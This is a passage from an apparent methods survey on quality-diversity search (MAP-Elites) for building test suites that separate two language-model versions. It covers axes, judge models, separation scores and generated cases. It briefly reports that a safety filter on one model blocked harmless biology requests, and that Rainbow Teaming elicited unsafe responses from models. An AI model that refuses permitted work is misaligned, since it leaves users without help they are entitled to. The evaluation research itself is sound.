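A test case's position on a response axis also changes when the model changes. A road keeps its number of turns when a developer retrains the network, but if the car now holds its lane better, the same road belongs in a different cell. With two models, a test case has two positions from the start. Suppose the rows of the word-problem grid represented answer length, and A solved a problem in 120 words where B took 300. The problem could go in A's row, B's row, or the row for the average, 210 words. If problems are placed by A's answers, the map describes the older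 version's behavior, and nobody can add to it once that version is out of service. Using the average instead means that problems can change rows with every new version. It seems better to record answer lengths as notes on each stored problem and keep them off the axes.

The last option is to use the scores themselves. Marrero and colleagues built a descriptor from the solvers' mean scores, which would suit domains where good features are hard to define. It worked better when the solvers differed more, because solvers that behave alike return similar values and leave little novelty to find. With four simple knapsack rules, it spread the instances much more evenly over the possible combinations of scores than a feature-based descriptor did (0.82 against 0.73, where 1 is perfectly even). With four near-identical evolutionary solvers, that advantage shrank (0.71 against 0.68), and the score-based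 descriptor spread the instances less evenly over the features (0.71 against 0.79).

Input features are a better basis than scores for comparing A and B under MAP-Elites, because the two versions' scores on a problem already determine its separation score. With ten answers from each version, a descriptor based on scores would be a pair such as (7, 4), and the grid would have 11 × 11 = 121 cells. Every problem in the cell (7, 4) would have a separation score of 0.3. Because all problems in a cell tie, MAP-Elites could not rank them, and the archive would only hold one example for each pair of scores.

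### Checking an axis before the search

A good axis gives the same value when measured again, varies independently of the other axes, is related to performance, and means something to people reading the map. These properties can all be checked on a few hundred test cases before the search begins.

When a generator builds a seven-step problem, the number of steps is already recorded, so repeatability isn't an issue. Repeatability is harder to achieve for features that people recognise but can't immediately compute. Zohdinasab and colleagues developed a procedure for such features and applied it to a network that reads handwritten digits. Three of them rated 30 images on five-point scales for boldness, smoothness and discontinuity (how broken up the stroke is), with two raters per image. If ratings at most one point apart count as agreement, the raters agreed on every image for boldness and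 discontinuity, and on 66% for smoothness.

The rule is lenient, because two people choosing ratings at random would agree 52% of the time: 13 of the 25 possible pairs are at most one point apart. They would agree more often if both favoured the middle of the scale. So the smoothness ratings were not much better than guesses.

The group then rated another 600 images and looked for formulas that reproduced the ratings. The number of light pixels correlated with boldness at 0.67, and the distance between separate parts of the stroke correlated with discontinuity at 0.90. The best formula for smoothness reached only 0.05, so they dropped that feature. They had added rotation too late for the agreement check, but they kept it with a correlation of 0.43. Their criterion was statistical significance, which any correlation above about 0.08 meets with 630 images. At 0.43, the rotation formula accounts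 for less than a fifth of the variation in the ratings, so a cell labelled "strongly tilted" will contain some digits that don't look tilted.

The search worked well even with these imperfect axes. The network was right on 99.8% of ordinary test images, yet the search found failures in more than 100 cells of each of its three maps, which had up to 25 bins per axis. It found between 1,163 and 7,292 failing images per one-hour run, depending on the pair of axes, while two existing tools found 43 and 111 in the same amount of time. These are all failures of one network, and a map of one model's failures may not resemble a map of the differences between two models.

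If two axes depend on each other, most of the grid stays empty. For example, if every step of a word problem brings in one new number, a problem with s steps uses s + 1 numbers. A grid with steps on one axis and numbers on the other still has 400 cells, but the search can fill only the 20 on the diagonal. Such pairs show up as correlated features in a random sample. Among the eight knapsack features, Marrero and colleagues found only one pair with a correlation above 0.29, which was the smallest weight and the average ratio of profit to weight, at 0.48. But they measured this on instances that their search had deliberately spread out, so random instances may show stronger correlations.

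Marrero and colleagues (2023) calculated how strongly each feature correlates with the target solver's profit to see which ones matter for performance. The correlation was 0.85 for the weight limit, 0.19 for the next feature, and close to zero for the other six. They kept the top six features, apparently ranked by signed rather than absolute correlation, since they kept the smallest weight (0.007) and dropped the largest profit (−0.054). This hardly mattered with correlations so small, but dropping a feature with a strong negative correlation would have mattered.

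Profit is also the wrong measure to correlate features with if the aim is to separate solvers, because a feature can predict how well a model does without predicting which of two models does better. A and B will probably both get worse as problems get longer, and if they get worse at the same rate, the number of steps won't tell them apart, even though it measures difficulty well. A more relevant check is to generate random problems in each band of the proposed axis and compare the gap between A and B across bands. This also catches a version that is ahead only in the middle of the range, which a single correlation can miss. An axis that fails the check may still be worth keeping if the developer needs to know that length doesn't change the gap.

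The axes also affect how well the search works. According to *Quality-Diversity Optimization* (2020), the central hypothesis behind these algorithms is that solving for all combinations of features together is faster than solving for each separately, because good solutions with similar features are likely to be similar. The number of steps suits this approach, since adding one step to a seven-step problem that separates A and B makes it a candidate for the next column. Topics have no natural order, but a mutation that changes the story and keeps the calculation could still carry a good problem from one topic to another.

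### Axes derived by a program

Since choosing features by hand is laborious and easy to get wrong, the same solver researchers have tried to automate it.

In the 2023 study, Marrero and colleagues used principal component analysis, which replaces many features with a few weighted sums that preserve as much of the variation as possible. They ran six novelty searches on the knapsack problem. Three measured novelty in the original features, using eight, six or four of them, and three measured it in a two-dimensional reduction of the same features. They report that the reduced spaces supplied 56% of the filled regions in the pooled results and the original spaces supplied 44%.

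Those percentages may count instances rather than regions, though. The study's breakdown by search matches each search's share of the 9,683 pooled instances to within a hundredth of a percentage point. The reduced spaces account for 55% of those instances and the original ones for 45%. A search could get a high percentage by returning thousands of instances from one small area. Only about a third of the pooled instances had a distinct set of feature values.

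The uniformity scores are better evidence. The most even single search used all eight original features and scored 0.51, while the reduced versions scored between 0.42 and 0.47. The reduced searches scored higher only when combined, with 0.57 for the three together against 0.53 for the three original searches. This is a good reason to run several searches with different axes and pool their results, but it gives little reason to replace the original features with a summary.

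In *Learning Descriptors for Novelty-Search Based Instance Generation via Meta-evolution*, Marrero, Segredo and colleagues (2024) used an evolutionary algorithm to design the axes. A small neural network with 46 parameters turned the eight features into two coordinates. For each candidate network, the researchers ran a complete novelty search for each of the four solvers and measured how much of the original feature ranges the resulting instances covered. The evolutionary algorithm then generated new networks from the best ones.

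The instances found with the best network's axes covered 115 of 160 possible bins, slightly fewer than the 125 covered by a plain search over the eight features. The measure also overstates coverage, because it divides each feature's range into 20 bins and counts each range separately, ignoring combinations. On the word-problem grid, 20 problems along the diagonal would fill all 40 bins of the two axes but only 20 of the 400 cells.

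The learned axes produced far more instances, 21,367 against 1,623. Some of this may be an effect of scale. The minimum distance between stored instances was 0.0001 for the learned axes but 3 for the original features, and the network can stretch its coordinates without limit, which makes instances look far apart. The change in the mix of winners is harder to attribute to scale. The rule that takes the items with the best ratio of profit to weight won 39% of the instances found with the learned axes, but only 2% of those found with the original features. If version B rarely wins, searching with different axes might find wins that the first search missed.

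The method is too expensive to use on language models at present prices. Ten repetitions took 160,000 novelty searches, each testing about 10,000 instances. With 20 responses per word problem, the same procedure would need about 32 billion responses.

*Benchmarking Quality Diversity Methods for Instance Generation in Combinatorial Domains*, by Marrero, Segredo and colleagues, is the broadest comparison. It compares three families of quality-diversity algorithms in three domains, using descriptors based on features, on solver performance, or on neither (which they call feature-free). Novelty search with a feature-free descriptor covered the most of the instance space. However, the diversity-focused search on round trips showed that wide coverage doesn't guarantee separation.

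For text, the nearest equivalent of a feature-free descriptor is probably an embedding, a list of numbers that a neural network computes from a text so that similar texts get similar numbers. An embedding might well place two problems about trains close together even though one takes two steps to solve and the other takes twelve. A developer who wants to fix B also can't use a finding like "B is worse where the second coordinate is high."

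That objection applies to reading the map, but the search can use different axes. Marrero's group routinely searches in one space and measures coverage in another. A suite builder could run one search on learned axes, pool the problems it finds with those from an ordinary search, and then sort them all into a grid by number of steps and amount of irrelevant text.

### Scales for the demands of a task

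The number of reasoning steps is a much less convenient axis for a suite that mixes legal questions, coding tasks and requests for travel advice than for generated word problems. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025) provides input features that apply to all these kinds of task. Each of its 18 rubrics describes how much a task demands of one ability or kind of knowledge. *Scales++* (2025) uses 16 of them, including logical reasoning, quantitative reasoning, verbal comprehension and knowledge of natural science. GPT-4o rates each task from 0 to 5 on every rubric.

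These demand levels come from the task itself and do not depend on any particular population of models, so they should stay the same as models improve. The common practice is instead to call a question hard if few models get it right, which means the whole test becomes easier whenever a better generation of models arrives.

*General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* reports that a predictor trained on these levels is good at forecasting whether a model will succeed on an individual unseen task, even one from a new benchmark. As with the knapsack features, this doesn't show that the scales predict where two versions differ. But the framework also produces an ability profile for each model, and the two scales on which the profiles of A and B differ most are natural axes to try first.

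A grid can use only a few scales, because 16 scales with six levels each would make about 2.8 trillion cells, while two would make 36. For word problems, "quantitative reasoning" and "identifying relevant information" are close to the axes in the running example, but they would probably be too coarse for it. Scales meant for every kind of task must reserve their top levels for very hard ones, so school arithmetic may fall into only two or three of the six levels. Within a narrow domain, counting steps is likely to be more informative.

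### When a judge model places the cases

The demand scales rely on a judge model, and so does any axis for tone, topic or how misleading a text is. In *Quality-Diversity through AI Feedback*, Bradley, Dai and colleagues (2023) showed that MAP-Elites can use such axes. They evolved short texts, such as stories about a spy and a politician, on axes that ran from romance to horror and from a happy to a tragic ending. A language model wrote the variations, judged their quality and assigned them to cells. To place a story on an axis, the researchers asked the model which of two labels fitted it and used the log probability of its answer as a continuous score.

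Equal steps on that scale did not correspond to equal changes in the stories. Bradley and colleagues think this comes from how instruction-tuned models assign probabilities to their answers. They replaced the equal bins with ones that are narrower towards both ends, and found on reading the texts that the new bins matched human perceptions better. Human raters agreed reasonably well with the model's judgements.

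Bins tuned in this way fit only one judge. With a different model, or a new version of the same one, the probabilities shift and texts change cells without being edited. The judge's version is therefore part of the axis's definition and has to stay fixed while the map is in use. Yu and colleagues' comparison of relevance grades suggests that such shifts can be large.

Even a fixed judge makes mistakes, and MAP-Elites magnifies them because a misplaced case survives whenever it beats the cases that belong in the cell. Suppose two cells have 25 candidate problems each. Half the problems in the second cell separate A and B by more than 0.2, but none in the first do. If the judge has a 4% chance of putting each problem from the second cell into the first, each has a 2% chance of being both misplaced and good enough to win. The chance that at least one of the 25 takes over the first cell is then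 1 − 0.98²⁵, so a 4% error rate among the candidates becomes an error rate of about 40% for that cell's elite.

On the finished map, these errors make a region of real differences look larger than it is. They also inflate coverage, since a misplaced problem can fill a cell that should be empty. Errors of this second kind are easy to detect when the cell is known to be impossible. If a judge had to estimate the share of irrelevant text in the running example, any problem it put in one of the 21 impossible cells would be a mistake.

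Rating the elites again after the search also takes little work, because there are at most 379 of them, compared with 10,000 candidates. A second judge or a person could do it. If the new rating moves an elite to a different cell, its old cell is left empty, so it helps to keep a few runners-up for each cell during the search.

The judge's accuracy also limits how fine the grid can usefully be. Suppose its estimates of some percentage have normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of five points, and the true values are spread evenly.

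| Width of each band | Number of bands | Cases in the right band |
|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 20 | 37% |
| 10 points | 10 | 61% |
| 20 points | 5 | 80% |

With 20 bands, most problems are in the wrong row. Averaging four ratings per problem would halve the random part of the error and, with 10-point bands, put 80% of problems in the right row. But it wouldn't help if the judge consistently overrates long problems.

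### How fine the grid should be

The budget also limits the size of the grid. With N candidates and b bins on each of d axes, a cell gets N ÷ bᵈ candidates on average. The table shows this average for 10,000 word problems.

| Bins per axis | Two axes | Three axes | Four axes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 25 cells, 400 each | 125 cells, 80 each | 625 cells, 16 each |
| 10 | 100 cells, 100 each | 1,000 cells, 10 each | 10,000 cells, 1 each |
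| 20 | 400 cells, 25 each | 8,000 cells, 1.25 each | 160,000 cells, 0.06 each |

The eight-feature knapsack grid is an extreme case of what happens towards the lower right.

A cell needs more candidates when good ones are rarer. If one in 20 random problems separates A and B well, 25 candidates have a 72% chance of including at least one. With ten candidates the chance falls to 40%, and with 1.25 to about 6%. MAP-Elites should do better than random sampling because it improves on the problems it finds, but it can't do so in one or two attempts per cell.

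Judging a whole cell, and not just its best case, also takes several candidates. Zohdinasab and colleagues called a combination of features failure-prone only if more than 80% of the inputs generated for it made the network fail and the lower end of the confidence interval was above 65%. At the usual 95% level, a cell needs at least eight candidates to qualify, even if every one of them fails. (The share is not the failure rate for random inputs, because the search bred many of these candidates from earlier failures.)

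A third axis can be added without collecting more responses if the other two become coarser. A grid with ten bands for steps, ten for irrelevant text and four topics also has 400 cells, with the same 25 candidates in each. Using 20 bands on all three axes, still with 25 candidates per cell, would take 4 million responses instead of 200,000.

Coarse cells hide detail, because only the best problem in each one appears on the map. If the first column covers one to four steps, its elite may well be a four-step problem, and a reader could conclude that A also beats B on one-step problems. A 5 × 5 grid also stores only 25 problems, which is a small suite unless each cell keeps several. For the running example, ten bands per axis might be a better start than 20. That leaves 100 candidates per cell, and a second search could divide the cells where A and B seem to differ.

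The bin edges also need care. Zohdinasab and colleagues let the map grow during the search, then rescaled each axis to span the lowest to the highest value any tool had produced. This is fair to all the tools in one experiment, but a single extreme case can stretch an axis and squeeze the rest into a few bins, and the next experiment will have different edges. Fixing the edges in advance and leaving the last bin open-ended is safer for a suite that will compare A with B now and B with C later. The edges can follow distinctions that matter to users, but how much weight each cell deserves is decided separately, when reading the map.

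## Scoring how well a test case separates models

MAP-Elites keeps the highest-scoring candidate in each cell, so the separation score determines which differences appear on the map. The examples so far have used the absolute difference between the two versions' accuracies. Other scores come from solver research, educational testing and work on benchmark quality. Most were designed for panels of many models, and they can rank the same problems in opposite orders.

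### Four scores on four problems

Suppose we add a larger model L and two small models, S and T, to versions A and B. Each model answers each problem ten times. The table shows the share of correct answers, using invented numbers.

| Problem | L | A | B | S | T |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| 2 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| 3 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| 4 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

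- The signed gap is a − b, A's share minus B's. It is positive where A is ahead.
- The target against the best of the rest is t − max(r), where t is the target's share and r stands for the shares of all the other models. Marrero and colleagues score knapsack instances this way, with profits in place of shares.
- The panel variance is p(1 − p), where p is the share of models that pass. It peaks at 0.25, when half of them do. Here a model passes if it gets more than half of its ten answers right.
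- The mean absolute deviation is the average distance of the models' accuracies from their mean. Accuracies of 0.9, 0.8, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.5 have a mean of 0.7 and lie 0.2, 0.1, 0, 0.1 and 0.2 away from it, so their mean absolute deviation is 0.12.

| Problem | A − B | B against the best of the rest | Panel variance | Mean absolute deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0 | −0.1 | 0.24 | 0.42 |
| 2 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0.16 | 0.14 |
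| 3 | −0.4 | 0.4 | 0.16 | 0.14 |
| 4 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The panel variance and the mean absolute deviation both rank problem 1 highest because the small models fail it, even though A and B tie on it. A search guided by either score would fill the archive with problems that large models solve and small ones don't, which is little help in choosing between A and B. Both scores also give problem 2, which only B tends to fail, the same value as problem 3, which only B tends to solve.

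Counting pairs shows why. If k of m models pass a problem, k(m − k) pairs of models disagree, and the panel variance is that number divided by m². Ten models form 45 pairs, and A and B are one of them. A problem that splits the ten models five against five has 25 disagreeing pairs, which may not include A and B. A problem that only B fails has just nine, but A and B are always one of them.

Comparing a target with the best of the rest can hide its lead over weaker competitors. With A as the target, problem 2 scores 0 because L does as well as A, even though A beats B by five answers in ten. The score is useful for finding where a model beats all its competitors. With only two versions on the panel, it equals the signed gap.

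### One archive for each direction

An absolute gap doesn't distinguish A's wins from B's. If A leads by 0.5 on a cell's best candidate and B leads by 0.4 on the next best, the archive keeps only the first, and someone reading the map could wrongly conclude that B has no strengths there. A signed gap avoids this, but it needs one archive for A's wins and another for B's.

A single search could fill both archives. Because b − a is a − b with the sign reversed, the search could score every candidate both ways and offer it to both archives without collecting extra responses. It should draw parents from both archives, or the one for the rarer kind of win will get few candidates worth keeping.

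Keeping only the largest gap in each cell can also mislead. Suppose the search tests 25 five-step problems, and A leads B by 0.5 on one and ties on the rest. It also tests 25 twelve-step problems, and A leads by 0.2 on each. The map shows 0.5 for five steps and 0.2 for twelve, but the average gaps are 0.02 and 0.2. People whose work resembles the twelve-step problems therefore have more reason to prefer A than those whose work resembles the five-step problems. Since the search has already measured all 50 gaps, it could store each cell's average next to its elite. That average should leave out mutated problems, because the search made them from problems it had selected for large gaps.

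### Discrimination in item response theory

Exam designers want questions that separate strong students from weak ones. *Do LLMs Give Psychometrically Plausible Responses in Educational Assessments?* (2025) describes their traditional measure, which is the correlation between students' scores on one question and their scores on the whole test. The table applies this measure to five models with total scores of 0.9, 0.8, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.5. Two of the models pass each question.

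| Models that pass | Panel variance | Correlation with total score |
|---|---|---|
| the best two | 0.24 | 0.87 |
| the second and fourth best | 0.24 | 0.00 |
| the worst two | 0.24 | −0.87 |

The correlation shows who passed, which the panel variance ignores. But it also treats any question that the weaker models win as defective.

Item response theory describes each question with a curve. In the two-parameter model that Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues (2025), in *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking*, use, the chance that a model answers correctly is

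P = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

where θ is the model's ability, b is the question's difficulty, and a is its discrimination. (These letters have nothing to do with the two versions' shares above.) A model whose ability equals the difficulty has an even chance, and the discrimination says how steeply the chance rises around that point. The table gives A an ability of 0.8, B an ability of 1.0, and a weak model an ability of −1.

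| Discrimination | Difficulty | Weak model | A | B | B's lead over A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | −1.0 | 0.50 | 0.973 | 0.982 | 0.009 |
| 2 | 0.9 | 0.02 | 0.45 | 0.55 | 0.10 |
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.13 | 0.475 | 0.525 | 0.05 |

The easy question discriminates twice as sharply as the one in the last row, but it is too easy for A and B, so it hardly separates them. Hofmann and colleagues account for this by choosing questions by their Fisher information, a²P(1 − P), which measures how much information an answer gives about a model's ability. It is largest when the question's difficulty equals the model's ability. The formula resembles the panel variance, but P is the chance that one particular model succeeds, so the best questions differ from model to model.

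This works well for placing a model on a scale. Hofmann and colleagues tested it on six models at many points during training. With ten questions per benchmark, it halved the average error in predicting a model's rank on a related benchmark, compared with choosing ten questions at random.

It works less well for finding regressions, because discrimination is always positive in the formula, which gives the model with the higher ability the better chance on every question. If B is the abler version, a question that A reliably wins doesn't fit the formula, and fitting will tend to give it a low discrimination. Hofmann and colleagues consider it an advantage that their method neglects such questions, since many turn out to have a wrong answer key. In samples of 100 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in many subjects, their method picked an average of 0.01 mislabelled questions, while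 random sampling picked 0.75. But a method that avoids questions with strange results will also avoid those that reveal real regressions. Giving each model several abilities would let A and B win on different questions, but Hofmann and colleagues got worse results when they tried it.

With only two versions, the theory adds almost nothing to a simple difference in log-odds of success. Rearranging the formula gives log(P / (1 − P)) = a(θ − b). If other tests have already fixed the versions' abilities, a problem's discrimination, a, is the difference between the versions' log-odds of success on it, divided by the difference between their abilities. The divisor is the same for every problem, so ranking problems by discrimination gives the same order as ranking them by the difference in log-odds.

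Larger panels make the theory more useful, but few suite builders have enough models. Hofmann and colleagues fitted their curves to 102 models. Chen, Le and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Benchmark Generation from Domain Guidelines Informed by Bloom's Taxonomy*, had only eight and decided against using the theory, because it typically needs 300 or more models whose answers are independent. Takayama and Shimizu (2026), in *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models*, point out that questioning one model repeatedly reduces the noise in its results but doesn't add respondents.

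An archive also violates one of the theory's assumptions. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) explains that success on two questions should be related only because stronger models do better on both. Paraphrases and questions with a shared context commonly violate this assumption. Many of an archive's elites will too, because MAP-Elites makes new problems by editing old ones, which leaves many of them similar to each other.

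*LLMs Struggle to Measure What Distinguishes Students of Different Proficiency Levels* (2026) tested whether language models can predict how well a question discriminates, which would save collecting many responses. The direct predictions of 42 models on reading questions for human students were unreliable. A better method was to have varied models answer the questions, then correlate their results on each question with their results on the others. Even so, this estimate's rank correlation with the human values was only 0.231 among questions of the same language level. Predicting the gap between two new model versions is unlikely to be easier, so the search has to measure it.

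### AutoBencher

In 2024, Li, Kaiyom and colleagues (2024), in *AutoBencher*, treated building a benchmark for language models as an optimisation problem. In their system, GPT-4 proposes topics, such as the timeline of the Industrial Revolution, and writes 50 questions on each. The system then scores the whole set of questions with three formulas:

- difficulty = 1 − the accuracy of the best model
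- separability = the mean absolute deviation of the models' accuracies
- novelty = 1 − the rank correlation between the models' actual accuracies and those predicted from earlier benchmarks

Models with accuracies of 0.9, 0.8, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.5 would give a set a difficulty of 0.1 and a separability of 0.12. Novelty is high when the usual order of the models changes. For instance, Gemini Pro had an average rank of 6 on existing economics tests but came 16th on questions about Fordism, while OpenChat-3.5 rose from 8th to 2nd. Novelty is therefore the closest of the three measures to what someone looking for regressions wants, but it doesn't work with only two models. The prediction comes from a linear regression, and a line fits two points exactly unless the versions tie on every earlier benchmark, so novelty would be zero.

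The search itself uses only difficulty. In each of eight rounds, GPT-4 receives a single model's accuracy on earlier topics and proposes five new ones that should be harder. Separability and novelty require responses from every model, so Li and colleagues calculate them only at the end, to choose among the topics already proposed. This greatly reduces the number of responses needed, and one run costs about $15. But the search does not target topics of middling difficulty, even if those are where two models differ most.

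The final choice maximises novelty + difficulty + 10 × separability. The factor of 10 compensates for the small separability values. Compared with existing tests, separability rose from 0.031 to 0.042 in history, from 0.011 to 0.026 in economics, from 0.020 to 0.031 in science, and from 0.043 to 0.047 in multilingual questions. In mathematics it fell from 0.178 to 0.122. Li and colleagues write that separation improved in all domains, by 1% on average, but that figure matches the average for the four domains other than mathematics.

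The weighted sum can rise despite such a loss. For mathematics, the reported values add up to 2.41 for the existing tests and 2.57 for AutoBencher's, even though separation fell by almost a third. Difficulty can also limit separation directly. If the best model gets a share M of the questions right, all accuracies lie between 0 and M, and their mean absolute deviation can't exceed M/2. If M is 10%, for example, separability is at most 0.05.

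Scoring whole sets also misses differences that cancel out. For two models, the mean absolute deviation is half the gap between their accuracies, so Singh's two compressed copies would have a separability of only 0.003, despite all their disagreements.

### Measures of benchmark quality

Chen and colleagues use the simplest panel score, the best model's accuracy minus the worst model's. Their questions test knowledge of guidelines for teaching, diet and caregiving, and the researchers calculate the score for each recommended practice. On the diet questions, the eight models' overall accuracies ranged from 55.0% to 66.9%, but the median practice had a gap of 51 percentage points between the best and worst models. The models' strengths evidently differ from one practice to another and largely cancel out in the totals, which is a good reason to score each cell of a grid separately.

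One poor model can produce a large gap everywhere, which is a weakness of this score. On the teaching questions, 35 of 36 practices separated the models strongly. However, one of the eight models, Mixtral-8×7B, averaged 20.6% on questions with five options, about the same as guessing. The six best models were within 6.2 points of each other overall.

Qian, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmark²*, evaluated 15 benchmarks with 11 models. Their discriminability score is

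(σ / mean) × √(share of model pairs more than 0.02 apart)

where σ is the standard deviation of the models' accuracies. For accuracies of 0.9, 0.8, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.5, σ is 0.141, the mean is 0.7 and all ten pairs are far enough apart, so the score is 0.20. If every accuracy drops by 0.4, the gaps stay the same but the score rises to 0.47, because the mean is now only 0.3. This explains an odd result in their comparison. Accuracies on ARC, a set of science questions, ranged from 56% to 95%, and those on SuperGPQA, a much harder test, from 9% to 40%. ARC had the wider range but scored 0.11, against 0.34 for SuperGPQA. The score would therefore push a search towards hard problems even where easier ones separate the models equally well.

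Another of their measures is even less suitable for comparing versions, because it lowers a test's score for containing the items that a developer looking for regressions needs. It counts inversions, meaning questions that a smaller model gets right and a larger model of the same family gets wrong, and converts the inversion rate into a quality score, e^(−12 × rate). Qian and colleagues regard a score under 0.4 as a sign of significant quality problems. If the slightly better of Singh's copies counts as the stronger model, 8.54% of the word problems are inversions, and the score is 0.36.

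Penalising inversions is reasonable because some come from wrong answer keys or lucky guesses. For a suite that compares model versions, it would be better to respond to an inversion by checking the answer key and repeating the question, and to delete the question only if it fails these checks.

Qian and colleagues also built shorter benchmarks from about 35% of the questions. Choosing questions with few inversions and high discriminability raised the discriminability score from 0.34 to 0.47. Choosing questions of medium difficulty also gave 0.47, so the panel variance, though crude, is probably a reasonable guide when the aim is to rank a varied panel.

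### When every candidate gets the same score

Problem 4, which all five models always solve, scores zero on every measure. One such problem does no harm, but if nearly all candidates score zero, the scores can't identify promising parents and the search becomes random.

Marrero and colleagues compared three of the best knapsack solvers, which generally find the optimal solution, so the gap in profit is generally zero. They replaced profit with running time, scoring each instance by the fastest rival's time minus the target solver's. This gave the search differences to work with, but the resulting instances show which solver is faster rather than which finds better solutions. Similarly, if models A and B both solve every test case, a suite builder could score the length of their answers, but the map would then compare verbosity instead of accuracy.

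A count of right answers can miss a real difference. If A solves a problem 99% of the time and B 95%, there is a 54% chance that both get all ten answers right and the gap is zero. The probability that a model assigns to the right answer is a more sensitive measure. Takayama and Shimizu use such probabilities alongside right-or-wrong results, and in their simulations, adding models with probability data improved the estimates for each question more efficiently than adding models with right-or-wrong data. But some providers don't reveal the probabilities, and a model that reasons before answering has no single probability to use. For the word problems, the program that builds them computes every intermediate result, so it could count how many each version gets right as a partial substitute.

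The search could also break ties between candidates with equal gaps by keeping the one whose average accuracy across the two versions is closer to one half. If that average is m, the gap can't be larger than 2m or 2(1 − m), whichever is smaller. An average of 95% leaves room for a gap of at most 0.1, while an average of 50% leaves room for a gap of up to 1.0. This rule would guide the search away from problems that are too easy or too hard for both versions, although gaps due to chance are also largest when average accuracy is near one half.

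### Selecting by disagreement when there is no right answer

All the scores so far need right answers. For open-ended tasks such as summaries or advice, one can instead measure how much the responses of two models differ. Ghosh, Srinivasan and Swayamdipta (2024), in *Compare without Despair*, sample five responses from each model and calculate

separability = max(s_AA, s_BB) − s_AB

where s_AA is the average similarity among A's own responses, s_BB is the same for B, and s_AB is the average similarity between a response from A and one from B. If these are 0.9, 0.6 and 0.5, the separability is 0.4. If both models vary so much that all three values are about 0.5, it is close to zero, even though any two responses look quite different. Subtracting the similarity between the models from the similarity within one of them prevents the search from mistaking ordinary variation for a difference between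 versions.

Ghosh and colleagues had people compare five pairs of summaries for each of 100 news articles. People favoured the same model in all five comparisons only 46% of the time, but their preferences were more consistent on inputs with high separability. A high separability score doesn't indicate which model is better, though, and it can reflect trivial differences. On one sentence-simplification benchmark, much of the separability came from differences in length, because the models interpreted the instructions differently.

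Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) selected test cases by model disagreement on a much larger scale in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*. They drew 150,000 random pairs from a list of over 3,000 values and had language models write a request for each pair that sets the two values against each other. In one request, a user wants a paragraph, with no caveats, promising the board that moving to the cloud will halve IT costs, which sets following instructions against giving sound business advice. They added variants in which the user clearly leans towards one of the values, and ended up with more than 410,000 scenarios.

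Twelve models from four companies responded to each scenario. Asking a judge model directly for a number had proved unreliable, so Claude 4 Opus first wrote a scale of possible responses for each scenario, from strongly opposing a value (0) to strongly favouring it (6), and then placed the models' responses on it. Each scenario involves two values, and its disagreement score is the larger of the standard deviations of the models' positions on them. Zhang and colleagues kept scenarios that scored at least 1.5.

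For two models, the standard deviation is half the difference between their positions, so a score of 1.5 means they are three points apart. In a panel of twelve, even splits reach this threshold more easily, just as they produce a higher panel variance. Six models that are three points away from the other six reach 1.5, but a single model five points away from eleven others reaches only 1.38. A panel score can easily hide differences between two closely related models, so scoring pairs within one family separately was a good decision. After thinning out similar scenarios, preferring to keep those that caused more disagreement, Zhang and colleagues had 43,960 that divided the whole panel, 9,245 that divided Claude 4 Opus from Claude 4 Sonnet, and 10,160 that divided GPT-4.1 from GPT-4.1 mini.

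They also checked whether disagreement between models is associated with failure to comply with OpenAI's published specification of how its models should behave. Three judge models decided by majority vote whether responses complied. All five OpenAI models failed or gave doubtful responses in 1.1% of random scenarios, compared with 5.1% of scenarios on which the OpenAI models disagreed strongly. If the specification were clear, varied responses should make it more likely that at least one complies, so the increase suggests that many of these scenarios expose contradictions or gaps in the specification. However, any two judges agreed on only 68% to 77% of responses.

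The comparison of Claude 4 Opus with Claude 4 Sonnet is the closest to comparing A with B. On biology, Zhang and colleagues attribute most of the systematic differences to a safety filter that Anthropic had added to Opus. It blocked harmless requests, including one for a study plan in synthetic biology. Discovering such a filter once would be useful, but a search that rewards disagreement could fill many cells with its effects and crowd out subtler differences between the versions.

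## Generating test cases in language and checking their answers

Moving a city in a round-trip problem always leaves a valid problem, but randomly changing the words of a question usually produces nonsense. A quality-diversity search over text therefore uses a language model to rewrite existing cases. The model can easily produce varied questions, but some have wrong or disputable answers, and a search for large gaps between two models tends to keep those questions.

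### A language model as the mutation operator

Samvelyan, Raparthy and colleagues (2024), in *Rainbow Teaming*, combined MAP-Elites with this kind of rewriting to generate test prompts for language models. Most of their paper concerns safety, where the search found prompts that led every model they tested to give unsafe responses. Applied to the word problems, one round of such a search has six steps:

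1. Take an elite, for example a four-step problem about a bakery with 10% irrelevant text.
2. Name a target cell, such as seven steps with 30–35% irrelevant text.
3. Ask a language model to rewrite the elite to fit that cell. (Samvelyan and colleagues make a separate request for each feature, so one call would add three steps and another would add filler.)
4. Discard the rewrite if its wording is too close to its parent's.
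5. Measure the rewrite's features to find the cell it belongs in.
6. Have A and B answer it, and compare its separation score with that of the cell's elite.

Samvelyan and colleagues skip the measurement and store each rewrite in the cell they asked for. They argue that a classifier can misplace cases, that a language model without a target may neglect whole categories, and that naming the cell lets them direct effort towards cells with low scores. But the last two advantages come from naming a target, which one can do and still measure the result. A request for seven steps can produce six or nine, and a six-step problem is still a useful candidate for the six-step column. Skipping the measurement makes more sense when only a judge model could place the case.

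Rewriting also avoids a problem Bossek and Neumann had with the five-neighbour features, where small mutations never left the corner of the grid where they started. A language model can turn a two-step problem into a 15-step one in a single rewrite. However, larger changes keep less of the parent problem. If only the bakery setting is left, the rewrite is practically a new random problem, and whatever separated A from B in the parent is probably gone.

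### Rewriting text or changing parameters

Another way to mutate a test case is to change one parameter of the program in the running example, such as an operation, a number or a filler sentence. The program then writes the new text and calculates the new answer. This takes no calls to a language model, and the answer always matches the question. But the search can only find differences that the programmer allowed for. If B has trouble with phrases like "all but three" and no template contains one, the search won't find that weakness.

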